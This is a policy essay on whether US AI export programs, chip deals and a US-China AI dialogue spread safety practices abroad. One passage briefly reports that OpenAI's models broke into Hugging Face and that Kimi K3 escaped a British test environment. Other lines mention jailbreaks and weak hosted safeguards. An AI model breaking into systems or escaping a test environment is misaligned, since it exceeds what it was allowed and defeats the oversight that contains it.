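In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment urged Washington to help American companies sell cloud services and models in countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Its reasons were mostly about money and influence, but it also expected safety to benefit. It thought American companies could "help foster beneficial AI norms", for example with stricter data-centre security and safeguards against misuse, and that Washington would have more say when other governments wrote rules on model safety.

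The full argument has four steps:

1. A customer chooses an American supplier instead of a Chinese one.
2. The supplier's safeguards come with the product.
3. The customer builds its own systems around the supplier's tools, so leaving becomes expensive.
4. Other customers, rivals and governments come to expect the same practices, and some of these become technical standards.

The first step improves safety only if the American supplier is more careful than the Chinese one it replaces. Anthropic is probably more careful than DeepSeek, but the Future of Life Institute graded xAI below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The American company also has to win the customer, which is hard where price matters most. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese cloud providers in South-East Asia typically charge 20% to 40% less than American ones, and Chinese state banks lend for digital infrastructure with few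 explicit conditions.

The second step holds for hosted services but not for chips. Anthropic monitors use of Fable 5 for attacks and keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A bank in Lagos that subscribes to the model gets this protection without hiring anyone who understands jailbreaks.

Advocates of exports rarely discuss a problem with the third step. Customers are most tied to their cloud supplier, because moving means new infrastructure, new software and retrained staff. They are much less tied to a particular model, and developers on OpenRouter have abandoned popular ones within months. Yet the model carries more of the safeguards than the cloud layer does. A ministry could stay in an American company's data centre for fifteen years but replace GPT with Qwen in the second year. The cloud company could put its own filters around Qwen, but the sale does not oblige it to.

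For the fourth step, outsiders must be able to see a practice, and someone must want to copy it. DeepSeek's framework of December 2026 may be a case of copying, since it covers much the same risks as the American frameworks. But DeepSeek published it when its models were among the most used on OpenRouter, so if American companies influenced DeepSeek, they did so without taking its customers.

### Huawei's phone networks

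Telecoms is the precedent people cite most often, and it supports the third step better than the fourth. In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and, together with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years. Britain could afford to switch over several years, but many poorer countries probably couldn't.

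Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, according to Wong and Fedasiuk. The reach is impressive, but the average is only about $200 million per country, half the price of the camera network the Philippines agreed to in 2018. In many of these countries, China may be one supplier among several.

There is less evidence that Huawei's practices spread with its equipment. Phone networks follow shared international standards, so a country that bought from Huawei got the same basic protocols as one that bought from Ericsson. Carter found that the effects of Huawei's technology in Africa depended on the kind of government that bought it.

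Britain also tried to exert influence in the other direction, from buyer to supplier. It was a large customer with its own experts, but it found it hard to change how Huawei worked. From 2010 a centre inspected Huawei's products for security flaws. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on problems the board had raised the year before.

### Who writes the standards

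Countries take part in international standards bodies through national members, and committees look for consensus among them. A company doesn't get more votes by selling more, so a supplier with few foreign customers can help write a standard, and even a dominant supplier has to participate to do so.

In 2025 China filed 505 proposals to the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, many of them about AI and the internet, and tried to lead work on 285 international technical standards. Wong and Fedasiuk, who cite these official Chinese figures, acknowledge a debate about whether the figures reflect real influence or a drive for volume. A proposal also may never become a standard that anyone follows. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is helping to translate its technical standards as a reference for South-East Asia.

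According to Wong and Fedasiuk, the Trump administration, by contrast, has treated these bodies as an obstacle to American innovation. If they are right, Washington is working hard on the first three steps of the argument and neglecting the fourth.

Selling abroad can also lead a supplier to adopt its customers' rules. Wong and Fedasiuk write that if more countries adopted Chinese-style controls on training data and content, an American company would have to build a separate version for each such country, leave the market or comply. Google faced this choice in China, where it censored its search results from 2006 and then withdrew in 2010, and its presence did not lead China to loosen its rules on search.

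### What the American AI Exports Program requires

The American AI Exports Program carries out President Trump's executive order of July 2025. The Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that delays and confusion had affected the rollout. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said in an International Trade Administration statement that the program would help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values".

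The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) shows which standards the department had in mind. It required groups of companies to offer a package with every layer in the president's order, from chips to applications. The table lists the main conditions.

| Subject | What the department asked for |
|---|---|
| Hardware | At least 51% American content by value, with exceptions |
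| Closed models | At least 51% American ownership and control, with exceptions |
| Open-weight models | An American company to deploy and support them; none from developers in China or other "countries of concern" |
| Data, security and applications | No suppliers based in or controlled by a country of concern |
| Cybersecurity | A description of privacy and security measures, and of the American or comparable standards they meet |
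| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| Safety framework | Nothing |

For the cybersecurity condition, the department names two sets of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, as examples. One helps organisations manage the risk of attacks on their own systems, and the other lists baseline security controls. A hospital that buys a package built to these standards should be harder to break into. But the standards don't cover whether the hospital's AI model would help a user break into other systems, and a group can instead use "comparable frameworks" that suit the target market.

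Officials weigh four things when they choose packages: compliance with the programme's terms, the order's policy goals, national security, and cybersecurity. National security includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", which could cover a model's ability to help make weapons, but the department didn't ask applicants for any evidence about that. On these terms, a package with xAI's models or an American open-weight model that refuses no requests would qualify as easily as one with Anthropic's models.

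The department excludes Chinese models based on who developed them, regardless of test results. Nvidia and other American companies publish adapted versions of Chinese models, and the department doesn't explain in its call whether it would count these as Chinese.

The programme will still bring some safety practices to buyers, because a package that includes Claude or GPT comes with the provider's filters. However, a foreign customer who subscribed directly would get the same filters.

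### What it had sold by late 2026

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported in July that the department had received 78 applications. On 16 November the department approved the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

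Approved packages go on what officials call a menu. American diplomats can then offer them to foreign governments and companies, and the suppliers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The department warns that approval guarantees neither a licence nor a buyer. By late November the programme apparently had no announced customers.

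The programme's effect on sales will be hard to measure even when customers appear. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If one of those governments now buys the package, the programme may have changed little about the sale except its name. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier asked the US government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market wouldn't deliver alone.

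A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, moves further from the idea of a complete American system. Companies can now apply for support with a single deal, and their offer only has to cover the layers the customer wants. For example, a customer could order chips and networking without an American model.

The largest sales so far have come from separate agreements between governments. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies will run there. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions strict requirements on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a data centre has to find out who is renting its computers.

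These checks are the closest that any of the official terms come to a safety practice, because a data centre that knows its customers can refuse to serve a criminal. But their main purpose is to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. The department's announcement includes no conditions on which models the chips may run or how to test those models, so a Qatari company could use the chips to serve GLM-5.3 without filters.

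So far, the programme exports products and some security practice. Adding a condition on safety frameworks would require very little of the leading American developers, which already publish them, and would mostly affect developers that don't.

### A hypothetical: 100 units of use

An example with invented numbers shows why market share and safeguards can move separately. Suppose AI use in a group of countries totals 100 units, divided as follows.

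- 40 units are American hosted services.
- 10 are American open-weight models that customers run themselves.
- 20 are Chinese hosted services.
- 30 are Chinese open-weight models that customers run themselves.

The American share is 50 units. The two kinds of hosted service, which keep a provider's safeguards, total 60 units. The table shows the effect of moving ten units.

| Ten units move | American share | Units with a provider's safeguards |
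|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 60 |
| From Chinese self-hosting to American hosting | 60 | 70 |
| From Chinese self-hosting to American open weights | 60 | 60 |
| From Chinese hosting to American open weights | 60 | 50 |
| From Chinese self-hosting to Chinese hosting | 50 | 70 |

In three of the four moves, the American share rises by the same amount, but the number of units with safeguards rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the third. In the fourth move, the number of units with safeguards rises but the American share does not.

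This count ignores how strong the safeguards are. FAR.AI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek's hosted service hardly hindered determined users. Suppose, again with invented rates, that American providers stop 90% of harmful requests and Chinese providers stop 20%. The starting position is then equivalent to 40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = 40 fully protected units. If ten units move from Chinese hosting to American hosting, the simple count stays at 60, but the weighted count rises to 50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 47. Moving ten units from Chinese self-hosting to Chinese hosting now adds only 2 to the weighted count. If the real gap between hosted services is anything like this large, winning customers from Chinese hosts would do some good.

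The arithmetic also assumes, unrealistically, that every unit is equally likely to move and equally risky. A bank may switch to an American service for better quality or support. But a ransomware gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines chose it partly because no provider monitors its use, so it will be among the last to leave. Gaining market share can therefore do more to protect customers from accidents and hijacked agents than to protect everyone else from criminals.

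### Customers who dislike the safeguards

Competing for customers abroad could weaken the safety practices that exports are supposed to spread, much as concern about rivals has already led some American companies to loosen their pledges to pause. Safeguards can also directly reduce a company's sales. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that keeping their data for 30 days carried "real costs for us with customers". One obvious way for a company to win back customers such as Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July, is to refuse fewer requests.

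Supporters of exports can reply that foreign revenue funds research, including safety research, and that a company with a comfortable lead can delay a release without falling behind. The Carnegie Endowment also argues that the revenue funds research, but it expects the money to keep American companies at the frontier and doesn't mention safety research. The point about delays is plausible, but a lead over China gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is a month behind.

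Buyers reward some kinds of safety. A bank wants an agent that attackers can't hijack and a supplier that keeps its data secret, so competition should improve both. The bank has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help with a pathogen, because the victims would be other people. Competition for market share therefore gives companies the weakest incentive to provide the safeguards that matter most for catastrophic risks.

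### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It said the government had given no specific details of its concern, and that the concern seemed to rest on a narrow jailbreak that revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

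Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the two it had withdrawn came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis of American licensing. Customers therefore lost the best models for 19 days but could still use an older Claude model. This was a nuisance for a company drafting emails, but it might have been much harder for a hospital that had built a service on Fable 5.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers might now need to check the nationality of a model's users. A multinational company can hardly run an AI service for its staff if some of them may lose access because of their nationality.

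Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that calls for AI sovereignty were growing and that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, "at least on the margin". A contributor to Lawfare thinks there is a similar warning in chip controls, because the gap with China narrowed during three years of restrictions. Just Security said India was also hedging against heavy dependence on American technology, and blamed a wider American move away from rules-based export controls.

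These are opinions and forecasts, and nobody has measured how many customers switched because of the order. Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter around the end of April, six weeks before the order, so the withdrawal can't have caused that. Their use kept growing afterwards, but cheap agents can explain that equally well.

Governments seem to have hedged more than they switched. Soon after the order, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI as part of the US-led Pax Silica coalition. The EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect the spread of American technology.

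In November, three days after the Commerce Department approved the first export packages, it published a further restriction, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Indonesia and Brazil are also on the Carnegie Endowment's list of countries that American exporters should court. American companies don't need these licences if they file certain reports, so the rule favours data centres that they run themselves. Such data centres may help spread safeguards, but they won't satisfy a government that wants to own its computers.

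American suppliers can't easily reassure foreign buyers that they won't lose access to a hosted model, because the supplier's power to cut off users is also what makes the model safer. Anthropic can cut off a criminal in Jakarta within minutes, but the US government can make it cut off everyone in Jakarta just as quickly. Foreign ministries can also see that the Carnegie Endowment lists a "lever to deny adversaries access" among the benefits of exporting American AI.

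Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Clear rules would help buyers plan for a withdrawal, because they would know in advance what would trigger one and how long it might last. Even so, a downloaded copy of Qwen would remain the only option that no foreign government could withdraw.

### An agreement with China

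An alternative is to ask China to raise its own standards. In the hypothetical above, growth in American hosting does not protect customers who keep running Chinese weights. Requiring Chinese developers to test models before publishing them could help with every later release, whoever won the market.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", in remarks quoted by Brookings. China confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to another AI dialogue.

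In September, the United States and China discussed AI alongside trade in New York, including how to share information about risks and warn each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical announcements, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange in November (by November in the American version). By mid-October, the countries had made progress on the notification system, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

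An exchange of views doesn't commit any developer to anything. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, sets a more demanding standard. It proposes that the two countries agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterwards. The September agreement partly covers notification and refers only vaguely to routine information sharing.

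The missing definitions could soon cause trouble. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment. It is unclear whether the American or Chinese government would have had to report its own company's model. Unless they agree beforehand on what must be reported, each can decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't count.

Bessent's aim is also hard to reconcile with open release. China's draft export rules would license open releases automatically, and the United States doesn't restrict them. If the dialogue led both countries to require tests before the most capable models became public, it would achieve something that American exports could not, however large they were. Neither government has announced such a plan.

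Mistrust and weak administration may prevent the US-China AI dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that a shortage of officials able to manage the talks may be a more immediate problem than suspicion between the countries. It noted after the May summit that Beijing had formally announced the dialogue but Washington hadn't. The two sides also wanted different kinds of talks. China preferred technical talks to political ones, as Quartz (2026) reported in July, but the treasury secretary was to lead the American delegation.

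Competition for market share could make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow work on shared risks unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. Chinese officials may find it hard to discuss release standards frankly with a government that is also urging other countries not to buy Chinese models. American officials may suspect that China wants the talks mainly to slow the United States down.

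Some people want both approaches. Amodei supports both export controls and coordination with China, and a strong American position might give Beijing more reason to negotiate. So far, one approach has produced a menu of packages and the other a channel for incidents, both of which are first steps that are easy to announce. The channel will first be seriously tested when a model from one country causes harm in the other and officials have to decide whether to use it.
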